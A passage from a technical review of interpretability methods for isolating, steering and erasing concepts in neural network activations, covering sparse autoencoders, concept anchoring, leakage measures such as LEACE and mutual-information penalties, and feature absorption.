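| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
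| Retained | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| New concept latents | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Retained and new together | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Discarding the lowest-scoring latents raises the average of the rest without improving any of them. The retained latents alone account for 0.084 of the 0.090 gain in interpretability, and they are slightly more steerable than the finished system. The row for the new latents matters more to someone who wants a named concept. These latents match their names better than the retained ones but steer less well, perhaps because they cover concepts that the SAE had failed to learn.

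Steerability also depends on the model that receives the edit. In Kulkarni's appendix, steerability scores in LLaVA and UnCLIP had a correlation of only 0.06 across the 1,329 concepts that had new latents in both. The two systems use different CLIP encoders and layers, which may partly explain the low correlation.

### Training a network to reserve a direction

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which worked on the concept bottleneck SAE, describes it as a tool for use after a model is trained. Concept anchoring has to start earlier, because its losses change the network that produces the activations.

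Fraser and Wielopolski tested it on a small autoencoder that compresses a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five numbers and then rebuilds the colour. The network rescales each compressed activation z to length one. Its training loss combines the reconstruction error, a term that spreads activations apart, and terms that position the chosen concepts. With v as the direction reserved for a concept, the positioning terms are:

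| Purpose | Loss for one activation |
|---|---|
| Attract to a direction | 1 − z·v |
| Attract to a set of axes | Sum of squared entries outside the set |
| Repel from a direction | max(0, z·v) |
| Repel from a set of axes | Sum of squared entries inside the set |

The attracting terms apply only to labelled examples, while the repelling terms apply to every example, labelled or not. The spreading term raises the cosine between each pair of activations to the 100th power. This gives about 0.37 for a cosine of 0.99 but only 0.006 for 0.95, so the term pushes near-duplicates apart and has little effect on other pairs.

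Fraser and Wielopolski reserved the first axis for red and labelled about 83 of the 96,064 examples in each training run, or 0.09%. They deliberately made the labels unreliable, and even pure red received one only 8% of the time. But the training data contained just 512 distinct colours, so each appeared about 188 times per run and pure red received about 15 labels. The number of labels is therefore small compared with the number of training examples, but less so compared with the number of distinct colours.

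### Suppressing and deleting red

Suppression subtracts the part of an activation that points along v, without changing the network's weights. In the selected four-dimensional model, it raised the mean squared error for red from 0 to 0.28, while the error for the other colours in the main comparison stayed at zero. For comparison, producing medium grey instead of red would give an error of 0.25.

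Ablation permanently deletes the weights that write to and read from the first axis. In the same model, it raised the error by 0.33 for red and by 0.34 for cyan, the opposite colour. The attracting term put red at the positive end of the axis, but nothing kept cyan away from the negative end. Suppression spared cyan because, in the form given in the paper's appendix, it acts only on activations that point towards red.

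To make deletion selective, Fraser and Wielopolski trained a five-dimensional model with two repelling terms, one pushing all colours off the first axis and the other pushing them away from its negative end. These terms were strong early in training, but the attraction of red later outweighed them. Ablation then raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the error for cyan unchanged. The repulsion also helps align the reading and writing vectors, because if every other colour is perpendicular to v, the same vector can both measure red and remove it.

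These results come from models selected out of 60 training runs per experiment, partly for their selectivity. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity as the R² for how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage to it. For suppression, R² averaged 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the selected model, at 0.99, was fairly typical. For ablation with repulsion, R² averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the selected model reached 0.98. Ablation therefore depended much more on the random starting point. Fraser and Wielopolski also had to vary the strengths of the losses during training because they found no fixed settings that worked well.

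The method can also reserve several axes for a concept that has no single direction. Another test confined vivid colours to two axes, where the hues could form a circle. Deleting both axes damaged all the vivid colours tested but left black, grey and white intact.

### Shaping a representation instead of recovering one

In a finished network, the concept's writing vector a₁ is a property of the activations that a method can estimate well or badly. The other three designs don't change the network's weights, so a mistake in their labels affects only the description of the activations. With anchoring, the analyst chooses the direction and training moves the concept there. Finding red on the first axis shows that the training worked, but not where an ordinary colour autoencoder would have put red or whether it would have given red a single direction.

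Anchoring therefore can't show how an existing language model represents toxicity. It is meant to make later control easier, and Fraser and Wielopolski argue for acting early because networks become harder to reorganise as training proceeds. The important question is whether the network keeps the whole concept in the reserved place. In the colour autoencoder, all information passes through four or five numbers, so there are few other places where the concept could be stored. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the residual stream carries information past every layer. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether a concept could bypass its anchor by that route, and how many labels an abstract concept would need.

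Deletion may also leave traces. An activation that has lost its red component may be unusually short before it is rescaled to length one, and someone examining the network could infer from this that a concept once occupied the missing axis.

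## Leakage between the concept and the residual

Leakage in either direction can be defined using mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero only if they are independent. Let s be the concept's true strength, y the target component, z the residual and u any other signal. The concept leaks into the residual if I(s; z) > 0, and another signal leaks into the target if I(y; u) > I(s; u). *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses the second inequality, where u is either another concept or the answer the network must predict. Comparing with I(s; u) allows for real associations between the concept and u. For example, if toxic text is often angry, even a perfect measure of toxicity provides some information about anger.

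### Three standards of separation

The easiest standard to check is zero correlation, which requires every coordinate of the residual to have zero covariance with the concept. A second standard, no linear predictability, requires that no linear predictor using the residual do better than a constant guess. Full independence requires that the residual contain no information about the concept.

For yes/no labels, the first two standards are the same. *LEACE* (2023) proves that zero covariance with the label, equal class means and the failure of every linear classifier are equivalent. The proof covers all convex losses, including squared error and logistic loss. With a convex loss, replacing every activation with its class mean can't increase a linear predictor's average loss. If the class means are equal, this replaces every activation with the same vector, so the predictor can't distinguish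 the classes.

For a graded concept, the three standards differ. Suppose s has a standard normal distribution and the residual is z = s². Their covariance is E[s³] = 0, although s determines z. If an annotator marks the concept as present when s > 1, the average of z is 2.5 for the marked tokens and 0.7 for the others. The label's correlation with z is 0.47, so a linear classifier detects the concept easily. If the annotator instead sets the threshold at s = 0, the label is independent of z, because squaring discards the sign. The same residual can therefore pass or fail a linear test depending on the annotator's threshold.

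### Penalties on correlation and mutual information

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to reduce leakage during training. The paper's image classifiers have a layer of labelled concepts and an unlabelled residual layer, and both feed a final classifier.

The simplest method is a cross-covariance penalty. Let C and R hold the concept and residual outputs for a batch of b examples, with one row per example and each column centred. The penalty is

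Cov = CᵀR / b, L_decorr = Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov²ᵢⱼ

Reducing every cross-covariance to zero removes linear leakage on the training data and takes little compute. But the sum as printed omits the terms with matching indices, such as the covariance between the first concept and the first residual coordinate, which matter as much as the others. The network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking the residual, since the next layer can magnify it again. AlignSAE prevents this by penalising correlations instead of covariances. Its swaps almost always failed without this decorrelation loss.

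Whitening changes the outputs directly:

X′ = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ(X − μ)

Here X is the vector that joins an example's concept and residual outputs, μ is its mean across examples, and D and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. Zabounidis and colleagues use iterative normalisation, which approximates this transformation in a few steps. Stopping early leaves some correlation but makes training more stable.

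Exact whitening removes all correlations in the batch, including real ones between the concepts themselves. It also changes what the concept outputs mean. If a concept c and a residual coordinate r each have variance one and their correlation is 0.5, the whitened concept is 1.12c − 0.30r. Whitening has removed the correlation partly by mixing some of the residual into the concept output.

A mutual-information penalty aims for full independence. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of C and R and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

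I(C; R) = KL(P_CR ‖ P_C ⊗ P_R)

Since this is hard to calculate for long vectors, the researchers use an estimate called CLUB. An additional network q learns to predict the residual r from the concepts c, while the main network minimises

L_MI = E_true[log q(r | c)] − E_shuffled[log q(r | c)]

The first average is over real pairs of concepts and residuals, and the second is over pairs matched at random. If the concepts help predict the residual, q assigns the real pairs a higher probability than the random ones, so the penalty is positive.

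The penalty can detect only the dependence that q can learn. Suppose q is a Gaussian with constant variance and a mean that is linear in c. For c = s and r = s², the mean of the best such q does not depend on c, so the estimated mutual information is zero. A more flexible q would detect the dependence, but it would require training a larger network alongside the main one.

### Closed-form erasure

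LEACE, the method that gives its paper its name, edits finished activations and needs no training loop. It makes the smallest change that prevents every linear classifier from detecting the labelled concept:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and P projects onto the directions in whitened space that correlate with the labels. The formula whitens the activation, isolates its component along those directions, converts that component back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from the activation.

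For a single yes/no label and centred activations, LEACE leaves the residual x − a(w·x), where a is the difference of means and w is the matching reading vector, found by inverting the pattern formula. Independent component extraction gives the same residual when the analyst fixes the writing vector at a. In the two-source example with clean labels, LEACE subtracts a₁s₁ and leaves (0.6s₂, 0.8s₂), which keeps the second source intact. Projecting perpendicular to a₁ also removes s₁ but leaves only (0, 0.8s₂). The mean squared change is 1 for LEACE and 1.36 for the perpendicular projection.

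The guarantee applies only to linear predictors, and only on the data that LEACE was fitted to. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how well predictors can still detect an erased concept outside these limits. They used LEACE to erase facial attributes from four image models' embeddings of CelebA photographs, testing 85 pairs of attributes. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random image with the attribute above a random one without it (0.5 for guessing).

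On the fitting data, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as the theory requires. On photographs of other people, linear probes scored between 0.538 and 0.554, and small neural networks between 0.863 and 0.903. LEACE therefore removed nearly all the linear information but left a strong nonlinear signal.

This matters less if the rest of the network reads concepts linearly. *LEACE* cites evidence that networks store features in linear subspaces, and proposes "concept scrubbing", which applies the erasure to each layer of a language model in turn. But *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) reports that information about a linearly erased concept may still leak even when the downstream classifier is a simple log-linear model.

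### The concept-residual benchmark

Zabounidis and colleagues provide the main controlled comparison of the three training methods. They used these datasets:

- CIFAR-100 has images in 100 classes, and the concepts are 20 broader categories. Knowing the category still leaves five possible classes.
- CUB has photographs of 200 bird species, with concepts such as feather colour and beak shape.
- OAI has 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, and the task is to grade the severity of osteoarthritis.

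The concepts are nearly sufficient for the task on CUB and OAI, but not on CIFAR-100. The experiments also include a version of CUB with the original, noisier concept labels.

During training, the final classifier received the true concepts instead of the predicted ones. Training the classifier therefore could not make the concept layer carry extra information, so the benchmark mainly tests leakage into the residual.

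After training, the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, then with those of a random image. Separately, they replaced the residual with an unrelated one. If the classifier relies on the concepts, using those of a random image should sharply reduce its accuracy. The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Method | No change | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
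|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | No remedy | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-covariance | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Whitening | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mutual information | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| CUB | No remedy | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| CUB | Cross-covariance | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| CUB | Whitening | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
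| CUB | Mutual information | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| OAI | No remedy | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| OAI | Cross-covariance | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| OAI | Whitening | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| OAI | Mutual information | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

On CIFAR-100, random concepts barely changed the accuracy of models trained with a cross-covariance penalty or whitening. Their residuals contained the category, so the classifier could ignore the concept layer. With the mutual-information penalty, accuracy fell to 0.08. A random category is correct one time in 20, so a classifier that relied entirely on the concept layer for the category would score about 0.04. Some leakage therefore probably remained.

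Testing with true concepts alone would not have shown some of these differences. On CUB, whitening and the mutual-information penalty both score 0.96 with true concepts, but with random concepts whitening scores 0.60 and the penalty scores 0.19. On OAI, the two methods give similar results with random concepts, but a random residual lowers accuracy by 0.15 for whitening and 0.01 for the mutual-information penalty.

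The mutual-information penalty reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.03 on CUB and 0.05 on OAI. On the noisy version of CUB, it also lowered accuracy with true concepts, from 0.77 to 0.75, probably because it forced the classifier to rely on poor labels.

These tests show only what the final classifier uses. The residual could still contain a complete copy of the concept that this classifier doesn't use but another could.

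Zabounidis and colleagues also checked whether measured leakage predicts accuracy with true concepts. On CIFAR-100 with eight residual coordinates, estimated mutual information explained 88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 13% for cross-correlation. But on CUB, cross-correlation was the better predictor for five of the seven residual sizes. They conclude that mutual information is generally the better predictor except for small residuals, though the CUB results support this only weakly.

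*Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, 2026), a follow-up with two more datasets, again found strong overlap between concepts and residuals in standard models. Training with a mutual-information penalty restored the models' reliance on concepts, this time without reducing predictive performance. This supports the earlier ranking, but the two studies share a lead author, so they are not fully independent.

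### Testing a residual for the concept

The direct test for leakage is to train linear and nonlinear predictors of the concept on the residual and score them on new data. He and colleagues used data from separate groups of people or patients to fit the eraser, train the predictors and test them. For text, the equivalent would be to use separate documents for each step, and preferably to test on some kinds of text that were absent from the fitting data. Each kind of text also needs its own score, because correlations of opposite sign can cancel out when the kinds are pooled.

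The residual contains information about the concept if a predictor can use it to predict the concept on held-out data. The information may still be there when the predictor fails, in a form that the predictor could not learn. He and colleagues encountered this problem when they erased chest tubes from X-ray embeddings. Their automatic procedure, which sometimes chose logistic regression over a neural network, gave an AUROC of 0.648 for one model's embeddings, but the neural network alone reached 0.731.

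A more powerful predictor does not always reveal leakage. If z = s² and s is equally likely to be √z or −√z, even the best nonlinear regression of s on z always predicts zero, although z determines |s| exactly. The choice of target can therefore hide leakage as easily as the choice of predictor.

A residual can also contain information that can be recovered only by combining the residual with another variable. In an example from He and colleagues, W and Z are independent coin flips, and the residual records only whether they differ. The residual alone gives no information about Z, but someone who also knows W can work out Z exactly.

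Another test is to change the concept and check whether the residual changes. For a linear method, adding the estimated writing vector to the activation cannot detect leakage, because the blocking matrix cancels that vector even if it is wrong. In the two-source example, confounded labels gave the direction (1.3, 0.4) and the residual 0.4s₁ − 0.8s₂. Adding (1.3, 0.4) to the activation leaves this residual unchanged, but raising s₁ alone by one changes it by 0.4. The analyst therefore has to change the input, for instance by using pairs of texts that differ only in toxicity.

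In an SAE, it is more informative to add the reserved latent's decoder column to the activation and encode the result, because each free latent has its own reading vector and may respond to the edit.

### Leakage into the target component

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) measured leakage in the opposite direction in concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of concepts and then use only those predictions to choose a label. If the predicted concepts are more informative about the label than the true concepts are, the predictions must contain information that the true concepts don't.

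To measure this, Debole and colleagues rank the k concepts from least to most correlated with the label. For each ℓ from 1 to k, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the predicted values. They then compare the F₁ scores, an accuracy measure that balances false alarms against misses:

gap_ℓ = F₁(predicted) − F₁(true)

LEAK = Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (kZ)

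Z is 1 minus the average F₁ score with true concepts, which makes the highest possible value of LEAK equal to 1.

They also measure disentanglement, or whether each output is informative about only one concept. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicts the true concepts from the outputs. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of output i's importance that goes to concept j, the output's score is

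Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_k Pᵢⱼ

The score is 1 if all the importance goes to one concept and 0 if it is spread evenly.

Concepts can leak even when a model detects them accurately. On Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated scenes, a model trained on expert labels scored 0.99 for both concept detection and disentanglement, but its LEAK was 0.18. Replacing expert labels with automatic ones can make the leakage much worse. On CelebA, LEAK was 0.41 with expert labels and 0.99 with labels from a vision-language model.

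A low LEAK score is also hard to interpret. On CUB, the LF-CBM model scored 0.01 for leakage but only 0.19 for disentanglement. LEAK ignores negative gaps, so inaccurate concepts can lower the score just by being less informative. Debole and colleagues also note that a linear classifier may fail to extract information that one concept carries about another in nonlinear form.

One remedy is to give the final classifier only a yes or no for each concept. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that earlier researchers recommended also training the concept predictor and the classifier separately. Separate training lowers accuracy because the two parts can't adapt to each other. For a graded concept such as toxicity, a yes/no output would also discard the strength that the analyst wants to measure.

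### When two concepts are correlated

If s₁ and s₂ have a correlation of 0.5, as in the Concept-SAE example, linearly erasing s₁ leaves the residual a₂(s₂ − 0.5s₁), which is uncorrelated with s₁. If the sources are jointly Gaussian, the residual is also independent of s₁, so it meets all three standards. But it explains only 75% of the variance of s₂, and anyone who knows s₂ can calculate s₁ exactly from the residual.

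A residual that keeps a₂s₂ would preserve s₂ completely and contain no information about s₁ beyond what s₂ contains. But it would have a correlation of 0.5 with s₁ and fail all three standards.

He and colleagues prove that a similar conflict arises for any two associated yes/no labels, W and Z. Suppose Z has been erased linearly. Let q be the share of examples with W = 1. Within each class w, let c_w be the residual's covariance with Z, ρ_w the share of examples with Z = 1, and μ_w the residual's mean. Then

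(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ = −q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

If W and Z are associated and the residual still has different means for the two classes of W, the right-hand side is not zero. At least one of c₀ and c₁ is then nonzero, so Z is still linearly readable among examples with the same W. Removing this remaining signal would require giving up either the linear signal for W or the overall erasure of Z.

The practical example uses hospital chest X-rays. The task was to detect pneumothorax, or air trapped around a lung, and the concept to erase was the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. About 88% of images with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one.

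| AUROC | Original | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The last column shows an alternative that He and colleagues propose, which removes only the linear differences between images with the same diagnosis. It recovers most of the linear accuracy that LEACE loses, and leaks about as much as LEACE does within each diagnosis. Testing on all images would wrongly make it look like the worse eraser, because the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

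For toxicity and anger, the corresponding test would compare toxic and non-toxic texts that are equally angry. The alternative eraser would then keep the anger signal and remove only the linear differences between those texts. However, its benefit depends on a strong association between the two concepts. On CelebA, where most attribute pairs were weakly associated, its advantage over LEACE in linear accuracy was small and not statistically significant. The X-ray result also comes from a single pair of concepts, and each test group had only 34 images that showed a tube but no pneumothorax.

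### Whether all leakage is harmful

Critics argue that leakage makes corrections to concepts unpredictable, leaves explanations incomplete and encourages models to learn shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign and often necessary, because a list of concepts rarely covers everything a task requires.

Espinosa Zarlenga supports this with a model that had 22 labelled bird concepts and 500 unlabelled outputs. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts, and detected the concepts about as well as that model did. Training included an extra loss, L_int, which is the prediction error after every predicted concept is replaced by its true value. With this loss, the final classifier used the concepts much as the restricted model did. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species matched the restricted model's,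 compared with 2.0 without the loss.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual R contains everything in the input X that helps to predict the answer Y and is missing from the true concepts C.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). What concept i adds to the prediction is in the part C̄ᵢ that a user changes when correcting it. Rᵢ is the rest of that concept's representation, and Ĉ₋ᵢ and C₋ᵢ are the other concepts' representations and true values.

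Part of this dispute is about terminology. If beak shape is not on the list of concepts and is independent of those that are, a residual that records beak shape doesn't leak under the definition used here. The gain from 47.6% to 73.3% is therefore a good argument for having a residual, but a much weaker one for letting the residual duplicate the named concepts.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two conditions don't make corrections safe. Correcting a concept can increase the prediction error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The final classifier may have learned to combine the residual with a predicted concept, including its mistakes. Correcting only the concept then gives the classifier a combination that didn't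 occur in training. Steering a language model could cause the same problem, since it changes the target component but not the residual.

Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that properties of the representation alone can't guarantee that corrections will help, because that also depends on the classifier. But Verghese and colleagues found that L_int, which also trains the classifier, doesn't solve the problem. They trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the sampled sequences of corrections, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections.

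Verghese and colleagues then added a loss penalising any single correction that increases the error. The share of harmful sequences fell to 51.4%, and the average of the largest increases in error fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. The second figure is a better measure of severity, because even a tiny increase makes a sequence count as harmful. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78% throughout. Harm was more common when the listed concepts left more of the task unexplained.

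## Where independence and linear mixing fail

Better labels and losses reduce leakage, but some remains even with perfect labels because the activations do not fit the methods' assumptions. ICA assumes that sources are independent, an SAE assumes that they are sparse, and both assume that they add along fixed directions. Each assumption fails in some cases in language models.

### When the data determine the components

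Squires and Ravikumar treat concept extraction as recovering a model that could have generated the activations. They ask which changes to the concepts would leave the activations the same and still satisfy the model's assumptions. The components are identifiable if the only such changes are harmless, such as reordering. In ICA, for example, the assumption that the components are non-Gaussian rules out the rotations that whitening still allows.

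| | Linear ICA | Sparse dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Independent, at most one Gaussian | At most s active at once, and every combination of up to s occurs |
| Mixing | Linear, with no more concepts than entries | Linear, with every set of 2s writing vectors linearly independent |
| Left undetermined | Order and sign, if each variance is one | Order and scale |

If every set of 2s writing vectors is linearly independent, two different codes with at most s active sources each cannot produce the same activation. If they did, subtracting one code from the other would give a combination of at most 2s writing vectors that equals zero, with coefficients that are not all zero. In the plane with three sources, any two writing vectors are independent but all three are not, so the condition holds only for s = 1.

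SAE training does not enforce this condition, so Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking the decoder afterwards. An exact check is infeasible for large dictionaries, but the condition is guaranteed to hold if the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder columns is below 1/(2s − 1), which takes little compute to test. For s = 64 active latents, the limit is about 0.008. An SAE with 24,576 latents on a 768-entry activation can't meet this limit, because some pair of columns must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.035. Failing the test leaves open whether the dictionary is ambiguous.

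Neither result uses labels. Squires and Ravikumar list weak supervision as future work, along with the case where no model of the assumed kind fits the activations. Although a reference can pick one component out of a valid decomposition, there is no general reason to expect it to correct an invalid one.

### Correlated sources

Suppose that s₁ and s₂ each have variance one and a correlation of 0.5. If we draw the sources as arrows and let the cosine of the angle between them equal their correlation, the arrows are 60 degrees apart. ICA's outputs are uncorrelated, so their arrows are 90 degrees apart, 30 degrees more than the sources. Symmetric whitening splits this difference equally, turning each output 15 degrees away from its source, so each output's correlation with its source is cos 15° = 0.966. If a constraint instead holds the target output at exactly s₁, the other output is 30 degrees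 away from s₂, and its correlation with s₂ falls to cos 30° = 0.866.

| Correlation between the sources | Each output, symmetric whitening | Other output, target fixed at s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.988 | 0.954 |
| 0.5 | 0.966 | 0.866 |
| 0.7 | 0.926 | 0.714 |
| 0.9 | 0.847 | 0.436 |

The constraint therefore moves the error into the residual. Weak correlations between the sources do little harm, but at a correlation of 0.9 the second output loses most of its source. Even these are best cases, because without independence the least Gaussian rotation is not guaranteed to recover either source.

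If an analyst instead fixes the writing vector a₁ at its correct value and uses the orthogonal constraint from independent component extraction, the error moves from the residual to the measurement. The output is s₁ − 0.5s₂, which has a correlation of only 0.866 with the concept, and the residual contains only s₂. So even with a perfect reference, the analyst gets either an accurate measurement of the concept or a residual free of it. To get both, the analyst has to let the measurement and residual correlate, and then needs something else, such as labels for s₂, to link the reading vector to the writing vector.

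Sparse coding does not require features to be uncorrelated. *Feature Hedging* (2025) tested SAEs on a toy problem in which one feature was active on 20% of inputs that contained another and 10% of those that didn't. An SAE with enough latents for every feature learned both correctly. A narrower SAE mixed them when the L1 coefficient was 0.001, but not when it was 0.1. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it is hard to tell whether a given SAE is wide enough.

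If the squares of the ICA outputs are still correlated after the fit has converged, the sources are probably dependent. Correlations between the outputs themselves won't show this, because ICA makes them zero. A user who has labels for a second concept can also correlate the two sets of labels directly, though the result may reflect how someone collected the examples.

### General and specific concepts

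Threats are a subset of toxic text. Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular writing vectors of length one for toxicity and for threats, so that a threatening token has the activation f₁ + f₂. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs a strength of 1 on both, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single merged latent along (f₁ + f₂)/√2 reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so using the merged latent on threats lowers the loss. The toxicity latent then activates on other toxic tokens but not on threats, which is called feature absorption.

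The sparse dictionary result does not apply here because it requires some examples of threats without toxicity, and there are none. The pair f₁ and f₂ explains every token, but so does the pair f₁ and f₁ + f₂.

Absorption can also be partial. If the general latent drops to 1 − δ on threats and the specific latent supplies the missing δf₁, the penalty is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ goes from 0 to 1, so training meets no barrier on the way.

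A label loss on toxicity would reduce this absorption but not eliminate it. Suppose the loss adds βδ² for each threat and the L1 penalty has weight λ. The total is lowest at δ ≈ 0.34 when β = λ, and at δ ≈ 0.05 when β = 10λ. A loss that depends only on a yes/no threshold would allow more absorption, because the latent could weaken to the threshold without increasing the loss. Exempting the reserved latent from the sparsity penalty works better. The remaining penalty, √(1 + δ²), is lowest at δ = 0, so absorption no longer reduces it. The drawback is that only the label loss then keeps the latent from activating on non-toxic text.

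Fixing detection does not always fix the writing vector. If every toxic token is also a threat, an insult or some other specific kind of toxicity, f₁ never appears alone in a token's activation. The specific latents' columns can then compensate for any error in the reserved latent's column, as the free latents' columns could in AlignSAE without its decorrelation loss. An L1 penalty would still discourage long columns for the specific latents, but a Top-K SAE such as G-SAE would not.

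No published experiment seems to test directly whether a label loss reduces absorption. The examples in the G-SAE paper are mildly encouraging, since the toxicity latent stayed active throughout toxic sentences.

The specific concept can disappear instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this reverse case, in which related concepts collapse into one shared direction. In their model, each specific concept has the writing vector v + αrᵢ, where v is common to the family and the rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to each other. If k of them are active at once, coding each one costs λk under a penalty on the number of active latents. Using only v costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The shared direction is cheaper when

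λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

The threshold is infinite when only one concept is active, because replacing one latent with another does not reduce the number of active latents. It is 2α² for two active concepts and falls towards α² as the number of active concepts, k, grows.

This formula predicted the crossover within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings, but that check compared the two strategies' losses directly, so it mostly confirms the algebra. Trained Top-K SAEs are a better test, and their crossover matched the prediction to within one step of the sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings. The team then took word families from the WordNet dictionary and measured how much closer the decoder columns of public SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, were to each family's direction than to its members' directions. On held-out families, this gap followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations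 of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. However, the team chose this measure after an earlier preregistered one turned out to depend mainly on family size. Adding the family direction to the activation also shifted the output no more than adding a member's direction did.

Splitting latents further does not help with some groups of concepts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a finite group of ReLU latents, all active together, can isolate a concept only if no other example lies inside or on the boundary of the concept's convex hull. The convex hull is the smallest convex region containing all the concept's examples. If toxic tokens had strongly positive or strongly negative values of s₁ and harmless ones lay in between, no such group could isolate toxicity. The result concerns what encoder weights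 could achieve, so trained SAEs may do worse.

One response is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries in which the smallest must reconstruct the activation by itself, which favours general directions. Under a heuristic from Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, this lowers the threshold for dropping specific latents to α², half its usual value when two are active. The SAE therefore keeps the general concept partly by losing some of the specific ones. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) instead links pairs of general and specific latents through both their activity and their contribution to the reconstruction. The resulting SAEs learned many more hierarchical pairs than existing SAEs did and remained competitive on standard benchmarks.

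Absorption is fairly easy to detect with labels. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which looks for tokens where a linear probe detects the concept but the concept's main latents miss it. If another latent is active on those tokens, points along the probe's direction and contributes to the probe's score, it has absorbed the concept. To check a reserved latent, the user would run this test on labelled positives and read the missed tokens, where a cluster of threats would be hard to mistake for noise.

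### More concepts than dimensions

The best case for linear mixing comes from Klindt and colleagues, who argue that a network trained to classify recovers the features behind its inputs up to a linear transformation, if the mapping is invertible and every feature matters to the task. In one example, they took an image model's activation for an elephant, added the one for a pink ball and subtracted the one for a ball. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the activation for a pink elephant.

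Linear mixing does not guarantee an exact linear reading, though, as the third source in the plane showed. For uncorrelated concepts with variance one, the squared correlation between concept i and its best linear reading is aᵢᵀC⁻¹aᵢ. The covariance matrix C is the sum of all the aᵢaᵢᵀ, so these squared correlations always add up to d, the number of entries. For the three sources in the plane, they are 0.58, 0.71 and 0.71, which add up to 2.

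With 24,576 concepts in 768 entries, the average squared correlation would be 0.03, or a correlation of about 0.18. Prominent concepts can have much higher correlations because their writing vectors are long, which may be why probes often work well. But even a perfect reference cannot raise a linear method above a concept's own limit, which is the same for ICA-R, independent component extraction and a plain probe.

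An overcomplete dictionary with a nonlinear encoder can exceed the limit, because a threshold removes the small interference from absent concepts. Klindt and colleagues cite compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, as evidence that this can work. In practice, SAEs recover less than the theory allows. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) presents its negative result on sparse mixtures as a measure of this gap, and explicitly not as proof that recovery is impossible. A threshold also removes weak but real instances of the concept, which matters when measuring how strongly the concept is present.

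An exact reading of the concept would be constant on tokens that lack it. If the target's output varies widely on those tokens and a threshold improves detection on new text, interference is a likely cause, although contamination from confounded labels can produce a similar pattern.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

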